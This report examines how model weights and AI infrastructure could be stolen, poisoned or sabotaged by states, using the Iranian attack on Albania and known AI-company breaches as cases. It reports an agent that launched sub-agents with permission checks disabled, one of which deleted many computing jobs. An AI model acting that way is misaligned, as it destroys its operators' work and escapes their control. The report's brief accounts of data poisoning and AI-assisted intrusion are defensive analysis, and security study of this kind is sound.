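# Securing AI Model Weights and Infrastructure Against State-Sponsored Cyberattack

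## Model weights, AI infrastructure and what a hostile state can do to them

An AI model such as Claude or GPT is stored as a set of files containing numbers called *weights*. Each weight sets how strongly one part of a neural network (layers of simple arithmetic that turn an input into an output) acts on the next. During training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, repeatedly comparing its output with the right answer and adjusting the weights slightly. The files are worth stealing because the weights hold everything the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable software and chips.

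Criminals might try to steal model weights, but specialists worry most about state-sponsored attackers, which are hacking groups that a government runs, pays or directs. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should work on. A national strategy to deter state theft or sabotage of AI assets ranked highest for importance. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI companies, so some of the paper's recommendations would bring it business, though the ranking came from the people consulted.

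Weight files are large, though not by the standards of a data centre. A model with a trillion weights (also called parameters) takes up 2 terabytes if each weight is stored in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, and 1 terabyte if each is stored in 8 bits. Either version fits on a portable drive from an electronics shop. RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose study of weight security has become a common reference, estimates that frontier models, the most capable of their time, run to terabytes. It argues that this size helps the defender, since terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a document. Size does not protect the model's *architecture*, the plan of how its layers fit together, because an engineer can memorise it.

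### From the training cluster to the user

*AI infrastructure* covers the data centres, chips, networks, software and staff accounts that a developer uses to train, store and serve models. The weights pass through nearly all of it.

Training takes place on a cluster of thousands of specialised chips, each of which typically holds a slice of the weights in its memory. The training software periodically saves a complete snapshot, called a checkpoint, to storage, so that if a machine breaks, the company loses hours of work instead of months. The researchers who launch training runs and the engineers who maintain the cluster have access to it, as do some of the cloud company's staff if the developer rents its machines. The cluster also runs a lot of software that the developer did not write, from chip drivers to open-source libraries. This exposes it to *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker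 reaches a victim through software, hardware or a firm that the victim relies on.

AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself, now have access as well. A security blogger's reading of a company disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one deleted many computing jobs. No outsider was involved, but an attacker who took over an account with that much access could have done the same deliberately, or worse.

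Finished weights and old checkpoints then go into storage, and staff fetch them to test, compress or train further. Each fetch can create another copy to guard. RAND points out that few of these people need to read the weights themselves. Someone testing a model only needs to send it questions, and a company can allow that through an interface that blocks copying. Many more people need to know the architecture, because they work on improving it.

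The *insider threat*, the danger from people with legitimate access, is also plainest here. A recent criminal case shows that an insider can be a concern without going near the weights. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), an OpenAI engineer allegedly hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room where he had no authority to attend meetings. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reports that OpenAI said it had no indications that he took weights, source code or customer data. The complaint does not detail what he might have wanted to do with the recordings, so the case is so far evidence only about insiders, not about states.

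The last part of the infrastructure is the servers that run the trained model to answer users, a process called *inference*. These servers have to stay online all day, so the data on them can't be protected by disconnecting it. Their number also keeps growing. According to the blogger's post on Anthropic's disclosure, the company expects security to get harder partly because new computing capacity keeps coming online at several providers whose security varies in quality.

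Ordinary users of these servers never receive the weights. They send text through an application programming interface (API), a channel for software requests, and get text back. In April 2026, according to the same post, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key to Anthropic's models and could use one called Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. It could not have done so if the weights had been stolen, because the thief would have been running the model on other machines.

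### Copying, altering and stopping

An *attack vector* is a distinct way of getting closer to a target, such as using a stolen password or bribing an employee. What attackers do once they reach the target depends on their aim.

The last step in copying is *exfiltration*, moving the stolen data out of the victim's systems. This data may be the weights or much smaller secrets, such as source code, research results or the model's architecture. A defence that relies on the weights' large size does not protect these smaller secrets.

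An attacker might alter a model in place by tampering with its weights or training code, or by planting examples in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves in a situation the attacker chooses (*data poisoning*). The victim would still have all its files, and the model may well pass its ordinary tests. A government whose rival relies on the model for military or intelligence work could gain more from altering it than from stealing a copy.

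A hostile state can stop an AI company's work by destroying or disabling its systems. The usual tool is a *wiper*, malicious software that erases data. Iranian state hackers used one against Albania's government in 2022. At an AI company, attackers could erase checkpoints in the middle of a training run or disable a data centre's power or cooling.

Theft and sabotage require different defences, and these can conflict. Keeping copies of a checkpoint in several places protects against a wiper but gives a thief more targets. A cap on outgoing data hinders a thief but not a saboteur, who only needs to get in. RAND's study covers only theft and treats the integrity and availability of models as separate problems, so a company could follow all of its advice and still be open to sabotage.

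### Why a stolen model is worth having

Training a model is expensive, but running it is cheap. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that drew on experts from over 30 countries, puts the cost of developing a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) at hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND estimated that running a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At that price, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens before spending the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The thief also skips the data collection and research that went into the model.

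Although running a model costs little per word, serving the public takes vast numbers of chips. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty post, that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices and so would make no money by selling access, except perhaps to a model that nobody could buy before. This seems right. A state would more plausibly keep the model for its own hackers, weapons researchers and AI developers, where outsiders would have little chance of detecting it.

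Some of a model's safeguards are in the weights themselves, as trained habits of refusing dangerous requests, and further training on harmful examples can remove them. Others are separate programs on the developer's servers that screen inputs and outputs, and a thief who copies the weights leaves these behind. According to the blogger's post, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 generally, with broader screening, and kept Mythos 5 for invited users because of its skill at hacking. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 as well. Bengio and colleagues add that such a thief would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that gives developers a reason to be careful.

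Stealing a closed model is worth less to a state when it can download a good *open-weight model*, one whose developer publishes the weights, for free. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. On that estimate, theft gives a state a lead of months, which shrinks from the day of the theft. The lead may be larger for models that a developer has built but not released, since these may be well ahead of anything on sale. Even a few months may be enough for an attacker who wants to find flaws in an enemy's networks.

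A rival can also reproduce some of a model's capabilities without breaking in, by *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes Chinese firms saving development time and training costs in this way. Distillation is a substitute for stealing the weights. According to the blogger's summary of Anthropic's disclosure, each measure against distillation therefore makes theft relatively more attractive.

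### What a state has that a gang lacks

A criminal gang needs to make money from its attacks, so it looks for victims whose defences are weak relative to their wealth, and it can move on when one proves hard to breach. State hackers work to a government's priorities instead. They can spend a year inside a supplier's network before they attack the company they are after, and they seldom go to prison for a failed attempt.

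They can also afford to hoard *zero-days*, software flaws that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. No patch exists for such a flaw, so updating the software does not protect against it. Finding or buying one costs a lot, and each use risks revealing it, so states have reason to try stolen passwords first. But once a state has built a tool, using it against one more company costs very little. An AI developer may therefore face methods that a government paid to develop for other targets.

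States also have advantages that have little to do with computers. An intelligence service can recruit or plant an employee, pressure an employee's relatives back home, or tamper with hardware on its way to a data centre. A government can order firms under its laws to hand over data or open their systems, whereas a gang would have to bribe or threaten them. The leading AI companies seem to take this seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports on their recruiting and cites the chief executive of Strider, who considers big technology firms targets "in the same way" as countries. Strider sells intelligence about state espionage, so it has a commercial interest in promoting that view.

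Governments hold classified information about what foreign hackers are doing, and Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers lack the same access. A company may therefore be defending against outdated methods with no way of knowing.

The gap in technical skill between states and other attackers has narrowed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to work faster and against more targets with fewer resources, and CyberScoop, a security news site, concluded from it that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with Claude's help. They were looking for flaws to report as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used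 to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). So a small team can now get at least some way into a leading AI company. But states also have spy agencies and the power to compel cloud providers, which Claude cannot give a criminal gang. RAND sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and treats the classes as points on a continuum, which fits the current situation better than a sharp divide.

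### No confirmed theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented case, as of December 2025, of anyone, state or otherwise, stealing the weights of a closed model. That still appears to hold a year later. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the fullest summary, describes both companies as vulnerable to theft by a capable state but mentions no actual theft. The finding depends on what counts as theft. RAND wrote in 2024 that one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly in at least one case, arguably two, and cited press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral. There was no sign that a government was behind those leaks.

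The lack of public reports of theft is less reassuring than it looks. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A victim who does notice may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors. If a government learns of the theft through its own spies, announcing it could expose them. RAND included a few advanced attacks in its list of attack vectors because several experts testified that states had used them, although no public evidence existed.

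The absence of any public case of a state stealing a leading model's weights would be strong evidence against such a theft only if thefts usually came to light. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of a theft is 50% and that a theft would stay secret 90% of the time. The absence of a public case then multiplies the odds of a theft by 0.9, from 1 to 0.9, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 47%.

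American agencies say that Chinese AI companies extract billions of tokens from Claude and GPT through proxies. If so, this is indirect evidence that the companies do not have the models' weights, because they would have less reason to do this if they did. But an intelligence service could have stolen the weights without sharing them with commercial firms.

The evidence on how much danger the weights are in is therefore mostly indirect. It includes case reports of state attacks on governments and of breaches at AI companies; experts' estimates of what attackers can do; calculations and experiments on particular defences; threat reports, in which companies and agencies describe hackers they have caught; audits and the companies' own disclosures; and arguments about law and policy. Case reports come closest to direct observation, but they are skewed towards attacks that somebody noticed or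 the attacker wanted people to see.

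## The Iranian cyberattack on Albania's government services

On 15 July 2022, hackers working for Iran's government began encrypting and erasing files on the Albanian government's network. They had been inside it for 14 months. Albania closed its online public services in response and took four weeks to restore its main portal fully. The hackers wanted people to see this attack, and they published videos of it.

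This case is useful because three teams of investigators published detailed findings, which let outsiders follow a state operation from the break-in to the later leaks. The attackers were not after an AI model. The stage-by-stage timeline comes from *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), by the FBI and CISA, the American agency that helps defend civilian networks. Microsoft (2022) led an investigation for the Albanian government. It also makes the document server, mail server and antivirus software involved in the attack, so it had some stake in how people judged the damage. The earliest account, *ROADSWEEP Ransomware* by Jenkins, Haeghebaert and colleagues (2022) at the security firm Mandiant, relied heavily on malicious files that someone in Albania had uploaded to a public collection.

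### One portal for nearly everything

By 2022 Albania provided 95% of its government services online, according to CCDCOE's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Citizens used the e-Albania portal, and one agency, the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), coordinated the government's computing. The July attack affected utility payments, medical appointments and school enrolment, according to Industrial Cyber's *US agencies warn of malicious cyber operations executed by Iranian state hackers*.

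Putting government services in one place made life easier for citizens, but it also meant that anyone who got deep enough into one agency's systems could disrupt most dealings between Albanians and their government. The agency could not know which machines the intruders had reached, so it would have found it hard to keep the undamaged services running while it searched for them.

### Fourteen months inside

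The hackers got in around May 2021 through an internet-facing server running SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. The server had a flaw that let outsiders run commands on it, and nobody had installed the fix. The flaw was catalogued in 2019 as CVE-2019-0604, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre flagged it in October 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Iranian Hackers Hid in Albanian Networks for Over a Year*. Security agencies counted it among the flaws that attackers exploited most in 2020, according to The Record's *CISA* (2022). Albania therefore had at least seven months of public warning. Because a known, unpatched flaw was enough to get in, the case is poor evidence of what Iran's hackers could do against a well-maintained network.

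The attackers planted *web shells* on the server, hidden pages that let an outsider control a machine through a browser. Microsoft found that by July 2021 they had strengthened their access with a misconfigured service account (an account for software, not a person) that had administrator rights. According to the FBI and CISA, they began *lateral movement*, going from one machine to others on the same network, between a few days and two months after the break-in.

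The hackers then used a mail account they had taken over to search other people's government mailboxes, including those of administrators. They also created a new account with sweeping powers over the mail system. According to Microsoft, they named it to look like the accounts the mail server uses for automatic health checks, and gave it permission to act as the owner of other mailboxes. One group took mail from October 2021 to January 2022, and another from November 2021 to May 2022. According to the FBI, the mail servers received thousands of requests about eight months after the break-in and sent back roughly 3 to 20 gigabytes of data.

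Of everything the hackers did in Albania, this comes closest to a theft of model weights, but the two differ greatly. The upper end of the FBI's range is a hundredth of the 2 terabytes that a model with a trillion weights can take up. Mail servers also send out mail all day, so a few extra gigabytes are easy to overlook. The Albanian case doesn't show whether the same people could have copied terabytes out of a guarded AI cluster.

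According to the FBI and CISA, the hackers did most of their network exploration and password theft in May and June 2022, shortly before the attack. They used two compromised accounts for most of their connections to the government's virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff log in from outside. They scanned the network to identify its machines and harvested passwords from the computers they reached.

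Microsoft attributes the operation to four groups. One broke in and stole mail, a second stole more mail, a third probed the victim's systems, and a fourth did the encrypting and wiping. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking campaigns and techniques, also lists several Iran-linked groups as participants.

Microsoft noticed a precedent for this division of labour. In 2019 Iranian state hackers used a wiper called ZeroCleare against an energy company in the Middle East. IBM's investigators judged that one group had gained access nearly a year earlier and that a second group, which they could not identify, did the wiping.

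These two cases suggest that a government can use access it first wanted for spying to destroy data once its politics change. Two cases are not many, and long intrusions that end in a wiper are more likely to become public than those that end quietly. The group that broke into Albania's network had been taking mail from organisations in other countries, including Israel, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, since April 2020. A company that finds foreign spies on its network should not assume that they will only read its data.

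### The attack of July 2022

Microsoft found that, before the final stage, the hackers gained administrator access to the system that monitored the government's computers for intrusions and removed parts of it across the organisation. They also deleted logs and spread a program that switched off Microsoft's antivirus software.

The attackers then logged in to a print server and used it to send an encryption program to a list of other machines. The program encrypted every file except a few types, such as programs and system files, and left a ransom note in each folder. The FBI and CISA found that it encrypted only the first megabyte of each file, whereas Jenkins and colleagues describe it encrypting the whole file in blocks. If the FBI and CISA are right, much of a large database might have survived.

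The ransom demand was almost certainly a pretence. The message on victims' computers gave phone numbers to call for the decryption key, and Microsoft linked these numbers to senior Albanian leaders.

When the government's defenders noticed the encryption and started to respond, the hackers launched a new version of ZeroCleare, a wiper. Unlike encryption, which can be reversed with the key, wiping leaves nothing to decrypt. The wiper overwrote disk contents with zeros, using a legitimate commercial driver that gives programs direct access to a disk. For about eight hours, the hackers connected from one government server to one machine after another.

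Mandiant had a copy of the wiper but could not tell whether anyone had used it. The FBI could tell from the victim's server, where remote-desktop software had saved fragments of what appeared on the screen. Those fragments showed someone running the wiper.

The hackers may have prepared the attack in some haste. The wiper's internal timestamp is from 15 July, the day of the attack, and the ransom image was last edited two days earlier. This is weak evidence, because timestamps are easy to forge and the encryption program's is from April 2016. The encryption program also included a script to delete Windows' built-in recovery copies and stop backup software, but the FBI and CISA found that a typing error would have kept the script from running.

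Microsoft estimated that the attempted destruction affected less than 10% of the victim's systems. According to CCDCOE, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, likewise called the damage minimal compared with what the hackers seemed to want. Both had reasons to understate the damage, but the figure may well be right, and it is consistent with a national outage. On 18 July, the Albanian government announced that it had temporarily closed access to its online services and other websites, so the outage citizens noticed was largely caused by the government disconnecting its own systems. The government declared e-Albania fully restored on 12 August, though some services presumably came back sooner.

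An attacker who uses a wiper to destroy a tenth of a network can shut down all of it for weeks, because the owner has to assume the rest is unsafe. The same would probably be true of an AI company that found a wiper on part of its training cluster.

### Why Iran would attack Albania

Albania is a small NATO member with no border or obvious quarrel with Iran. Iran targeted it for sheltering the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an Iranian opposition group that wants to overthrow the Islamic Republic. *Iran's Balkan front* (Zaimi, 2022) recounts that radical students founded the MEK in 1965. After losing a struggle with Iran's new rulers in the early 1980s, its members went into exile, eventually in Saddam Hussein's Iraq. The United States listed the group as a terrorist organisation from 1997 to 2012. The US government later looked for a country to take in the members, and turned to Albania when Romania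 hesitated. From 2016, more than 2,000 of them moved to a camp at Manëz, near the port of Durrës, though The Record puts the number at about 3,000.

The attack's timing fits this motive. It came about a week before a summit that the MEK's supporters had planned at Manëz for 23 and 24 July 2022. The organisers called off the summit after warnings of a terrorist threat. In their ransom note, the attackers asked why Albanians' taxes should go to the "terrorists" of Durrës.

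Microsoft's investigators think Iran was also retaliating for earlier cyberattacks against it, which its officials blamed on the MEK and Israel. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow had claimed responsibility for several of them. The attackers' logo in Albania showed an eagle seizing that group's sparrow inside a Star of David. Some of the Albanian organizations they attacked were counterparts of Iranian ones that hackers had targeted with pro-MEK messages. The joke with the phone numbers copied one from an earlier attack on Iran's fuel pumps, which had displayed a number for the supreme leader's office.

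To send this message without openly linking it to the Iranian government, the hackers set up a website and social media accounts under the name *HomeLand Justice* in June 2022, before the attack. Their posts implied that Albanian citizens ran the group. According to the FBI and CISA, on 18 July the hackers used the name to claim responsibility for the attack, and on 23 July they posted videos of it. Jenkins and colleagues date the first direct claim on Telegram, a messaging service, to 26 July. Until mid-August, the hackers advertised stolen government documents, ran polls on which to publish next and then released them.

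The persona published email that Iran's spies had collected. Microsoft assesses that a separate Iranian state-sponsored group leaked it months after it was stolen. Microsoft also found that several social media accounts and a handful of real Iranian and Albanian activists had promoted the same message before and after the attack. It found no direct link between these people and the hackers, so they may have just agreed with the hackers' message.

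If the attribution to Iran is right, the case shows that a government will disable a small country's public services to punish it for a political decision, even when the country belongs to NATO. One attack is not enough to estimate how often governments would do this.

### How investigators settled on Iran

Jenkins and colleagues published on 4 August 2022, when Mandiant knew less about the attack than it did later. They had moderate confidence that the attackers had worked in support of Iranian goals, but could not name a group. Their best technical clue was that the encryption program shared code with Chimneysweep, a *backdoor* (software that gives an intruder continuing access). Both used the same encryption key and the same unusual reordering of the alphabet. Somebody had been using Chimneysweep since 2012, probably against Farsi and Arabic speakers, and in 2021 had packaged it with a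 picture of a former MEK leader. But the attack on Albania was much more complex than earlier operations using Chimneysweep, and the researchers wondered whether several teams had worked together.

A month later Microsoft, which had access to the victim's machines, concluded with high confidence that Iran's government sponsored the attack. It had observed the attackers operating out of Iran. The wiper contained the same licence key for the disk driver as the 2019 version of ZeroCleare. The encryption program was digitally signed with a certificate in the name of a Kuwaiti telephone company. Microsoft's records contained only 15 other files signed with that certificate, and several of them had links to Iran, including one from a victim in Saudi Arabia.

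An imitator could perhaps have copied the licence key, because IBM had described the 2019 wiper publicly. The certificate and the code shared with Chimneysweep would have been harder to fake. Signing a file requires a private key that few people seem to have had, and Mandiant describes Chimneysweep as previously unknown.

Microsoft also argues that because the attackers' messages closely mirrored Predatory Sparrow's, it is less likely that another country staged the attack to frame Iran. This argument seems weak, because Predatory Sparrow's messages were public and a forger would have had every reason to copy them carefully. The messages are better evidence of motive than of authorship, and the case for authorship rests on the technical findings.

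Investigators are less sure which part of the Iranian state was responsible. Microsoft had only moderate confidence that the groups behind the break-in and email theft were linked to Europium, a group others had tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. The US Treasury blamed the ministry. The Record, however, described the hackers as connected to Iran's military, and later reported a link between HomeLand Justice and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which is separate from the ministry. The FBI and CISA referred only to Iranian state actors.

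The American and British governments and NATO all publicly backed Albania's accusation. Their endorsements carry political weight, but the governments probably relied on much of the same forensic work, so the endorsements are not independent proof.

Iran denied responsibility for the attack. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, called Albania's decision to break off relations "unfounded" and said it served an American and Israeli conspiracy. The ministry also accused the MEK of carrying out terrorism and cyberattacks against Iran. Zaimi reads that accusation as an implicit admission, which is hard to accept because a government can state a grievance without admitting that it acted on it.

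### Albania's response and the September attack

On 7 September 2022 Rama announced that Albania was cutting diplomatic relations with Iran and gave the embassy's staff 24 hours to leave. No country was previously known to have cut relations over a cyberattack. Relations had been bad for years, which may have made the step easier. Albania had expelled Iran's ambassador and its local intelligence chief in 2018 and two more diplomats in 2020.

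Two days later the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister, Esmail Khatib, freezing any assets they had under American jurisdiction. Albania complained to the United Nations that the attack was a blatant breach of the norms of peacetime behaviour. It also considered invoking Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which NATO members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, but decided against it. NATO condemned the attack and promised support, and its council spoke of "considering possible collective responses" to such activity in future.

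On 9 September, the day of the American sanctions, the hackers attacked the police system that records everyone who enters or leaves Albania. Officials shut down the computer controls at border crossings and airports, and queues formed at the border. The FBI and CISA found methods and malware similar to those used in July. In the main text of their advisory, they note only that this wave closely followed Albania's public accusation and the break in relations, but a version reproduced by HSToday describes it as likely retaliation.

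Over the next two months HomeLand Justice published what it had taken. Zaimi lists the releases:

- On 19 September, a 47-page file with the border crossings of a former police chief and his family.
- On 3 October, 1.7 gigabytes of data identifying 300 people suspected of crimes.
- On 19 October, 17 years of records on the director of Albania's intelligence service.
- On 2 November, the names and contact details of 600 intelligence officers.

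The police denied that the list of suspects came from their database, and the authorities neither confirmed nor denied the leak about the intelligence officers. If that leak was genuine, it probably did more lasting harm than the July outage, because a government can't restore an officer's anonymity the way it can rebuild a server from a copy.

Albania also looked for culprits at home. In late 2022 its prosecutors began investigating several government IT staff for possible misconduct over the attacks.

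### Attacks up to 2026

Zaimi predicted in December 2022 that Iran would keep attacking Albania, but less intensely, because Iranian intelligence had lost much of its presence there when the embassy closed. She expected hacking to be Iran's main remaining weapon. The attacks have continued, and The Record reported in March 2026 that hackers using the name HomeLand Justice had since claimed attacks on the parliament, the national airline, telecoms firms and the statistics agency.

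It is often unclear how much each attack achieved, because the hackers benefit from exaggerating and the victims benefit from saying little. SecurityWeek reported that officials halted services during one attack on the parliament but said the hackers had not touched the data. Local media also named a mobile phone company and an airline as victims, but reporters could not verify this. In June 2025 the hackers disrupted services in the capital and took down the city's website, according to The Record's *Iran-linked cyberattack reportedly disrupts public services in Albania’s capital*. They said they had also copied data and wiped servers, and again gave Albania's sheltering of the MEK as their reason.

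Hackers targeted the parliament again on 10 March 2026, while the United States and Israel were bombing Tehran and Iran was retaliating against countries that hosted American bases. Four Telegram channels that had been silent for months became active again that morning, according to Alfa Press' *BIRN* (2026). The hackers claimed to control the parliament's servers and to hold its members' correspondence.

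The parliament gave a milder account, confirming that intruders had got into its systems and deleted data from some staff accounts but saying its main systems and website had kept working, according to Tirana Times' *Albanian Parliament Under Cyberattack Linked to Iran* (2026). bne IntelliNews' *Iran-linked hackers reportedly targeted Albanian parliament email system* (2026) reported that the national cybersecurity authority believed the hackers had tried to access or leak politicians' emails. The authority's director promised more information after a technical assessment, according to Arab News' *Iran-linked hackers claim cyberattack on Albanian parliament*.

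Рудич's *Публичная перепалка* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Rama accused Iran of a large cyberterrorism campaign to paralyse state institutions, and that Iran's foreign ministry responded with its own accusations. Five months later France directly accused the IRGC of destructive cyberattacks on French targets. Albania declared its full solidarity with France, according to Koha Jonë's *Sulmet kibernetike të Iranit ndaj Francës, ministri Hoxha* (2026). If France's accusation is correct, Iran is willing to launch destructive cyberattacks on large countries as well as small ones.

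Albania has since added AI to the services at risk. In January 2025 it launched Diella, an AI assistant for users of e-Albania. According to ODINT, an anonymous analysis site, Diella runs on the infrastructure of AKSHI, the agency at the centre of the 2022 attack. ODINT doubts that Albania cleaned up thoroughly enough after the attack to be sure that infrastructure is secure, and notes that AKSHI's network connects 220 government institutions.

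This source is unsigned, and the doubts it raises are not evidence that anyone has tampered with Diella. The dependence is still a real concern, because attackers could take an AI assistant away from its users by disabling its servers, without knowing anything about the model.

### What the investigators advised

Most of the advice from the case is ordinary. The FBI and CISA tell organisations to fix known flaws, starting with those that attackers already use. In Albania, this alone would have blocked the hackers' way in, although a state that wanted access would probably have tried another.

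For that reason, much of the advice is about noticing intruders. The FBI and CISA recommend watching for several gigabytes leaving a mail server and checking for web shells. Microsoft recommends reviewing remote logins, particularly from accounts that need only a password. Each month that intruders stay gives defenders another chance to notice them, but these chances are not independent, because a sign that nobody is looking for one month will probably go unseen the next. If they were independent, a 5% chance of detection each month would give defenders about a 50% chance of catching the intruders within 14 months. Albania's defenders may have had much worse odds than this.

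Both sets of investigators recommend requiring a second proof of identity at login, such as a code or a physical key, so that a stolen password is not enough. The FBI and CISA also recommend dividing a network into small separated parts. The print server needed to accept documents from many computers but had no reason to start programs on them, and a network that blocked this would have made the encryption program harder to spread. An AI developer could similarly block access to the weights from the many machines around a training cluster that don't need it.

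Microsoft also recommends a setting that stops other programs from switching off its antivirus software. Microsoft sells that software, but the hackers did switch it off in this attack. Their access to the monitoring system also points to a wider problem. Security tools need access to every machine they protect, so an administrator account for such a tool is one of the most valuable things an intruder can steal.

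None of these measures can restore data that a wiper has overwritten. That requires backups that an intruder cannot reach from the network. The advisory on Albania does not recommend such backups, but CISA and partner agencies had done so a week earlier, on 14 September 2022, in an advisory about other Iranian hackers who held victims' data to ransom. Offline backups would also suit an AI company's checkpoints. Someone who has only broken into the network cannot reach a disconnected drive in a locked room, though people with keys to the room remain a risk.

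## Known breaches, leaks and insider thefts at AI companies

The best-known breaches at AI companies differ considerably from the attack on Albania. Nobody wiped the victims' machines, and investigators have firmly tied only one of the intrusions, at Microsoft, to a government. But the people responsible mostly got in by similarly ordinary means, such as a weak password or a contractor's login. Model weights leaked in two of the cases, both times after the developer had given them to outsiders.

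### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. OpenAI has not said publicly how the hacker got in.

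OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). They did not tell the FBI either, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. The public found out in July 2024 because two people who knew about the breach spoke anonymously to the New York Times.

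OpenAI did not think the hacker had ties to a foreign government, according to Fortune (2024). It may be right, but its view is weak evidence because it did not ask the FBI, which might have recognised a foreign service's methods. Attribution is difficult even for investigators with malware to examine. In Albania, three teams that had it still disagreed about which part of the Iranian state was responsible.

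When the executives explained why they stayed quiet, they also left out the loss of researchers' conversations, which a rival developer would care about most. Such conversations can reveal how a model is built and which experiments failed, and a few pages of them could save a competitor months of work.

### Russian hackers in Microsoft's email, 2023–24

Microsoft builds AI models and runs many of the data centres that other developers rent. In late November 2023, hackers got into one of its old test accounts by *password spraying*, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts so that none of them locks. They used the account's permissions to read a very small percentage of the company's email accounts, according to Practical 365's *Corporate Email Accounts Penetrated and Data Exfiltrated*. The mailboxes included those of senior leaders, security staff and legal staff, and Microsoft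 later revealed that the hackers had also reached source code and internal systems, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* (2024).

Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began, and announced it a week later. It blamed Midnight Blizzard, a group that works for the Russian state (Microsoft, 2024). The attribution looks solid because the American and British governments had already tied the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service, though victims have some motive to blame a state, since it is less embarrassing to be breached by a spy agency than by an amateur.

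Microsoft thinks the hackers wanted to find out what it knew about them, which would explain their interest in the security team's mail. It has not reported losing any model weights, and nothing suggests that the hackers were looking for them. The case is still a warning for AI developers, because state hackers got from a neglected test account to executives' mail at one of the world's largest sellers of security software, without needing a zero-day to get in. A developer that guards its training cluster well could still lose a great deal through a forgotten account.

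### The Google engineer who copied chip secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The original indictment alleged that he first pasted the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection at the time.

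The 2,000 pages described the chips Google designs for AI, the networking cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They could have helped a company build the machines to train a model, though they would not have given it a finished one. Even at a megabyte a page, they would total about 2 gigabytes, a thousandth the size of a trillion-weight model, so a cap on outgoing data could easily let them through.

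Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own company, and he pitched it to investors by saying he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, in the two weeks before he resigned. Google detected the theft, reported it and testified at the trial, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

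In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven were for stealing trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed to his application to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he said he would help China reach an international level of computing power. They also argued that he meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

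Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions in August but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in it (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

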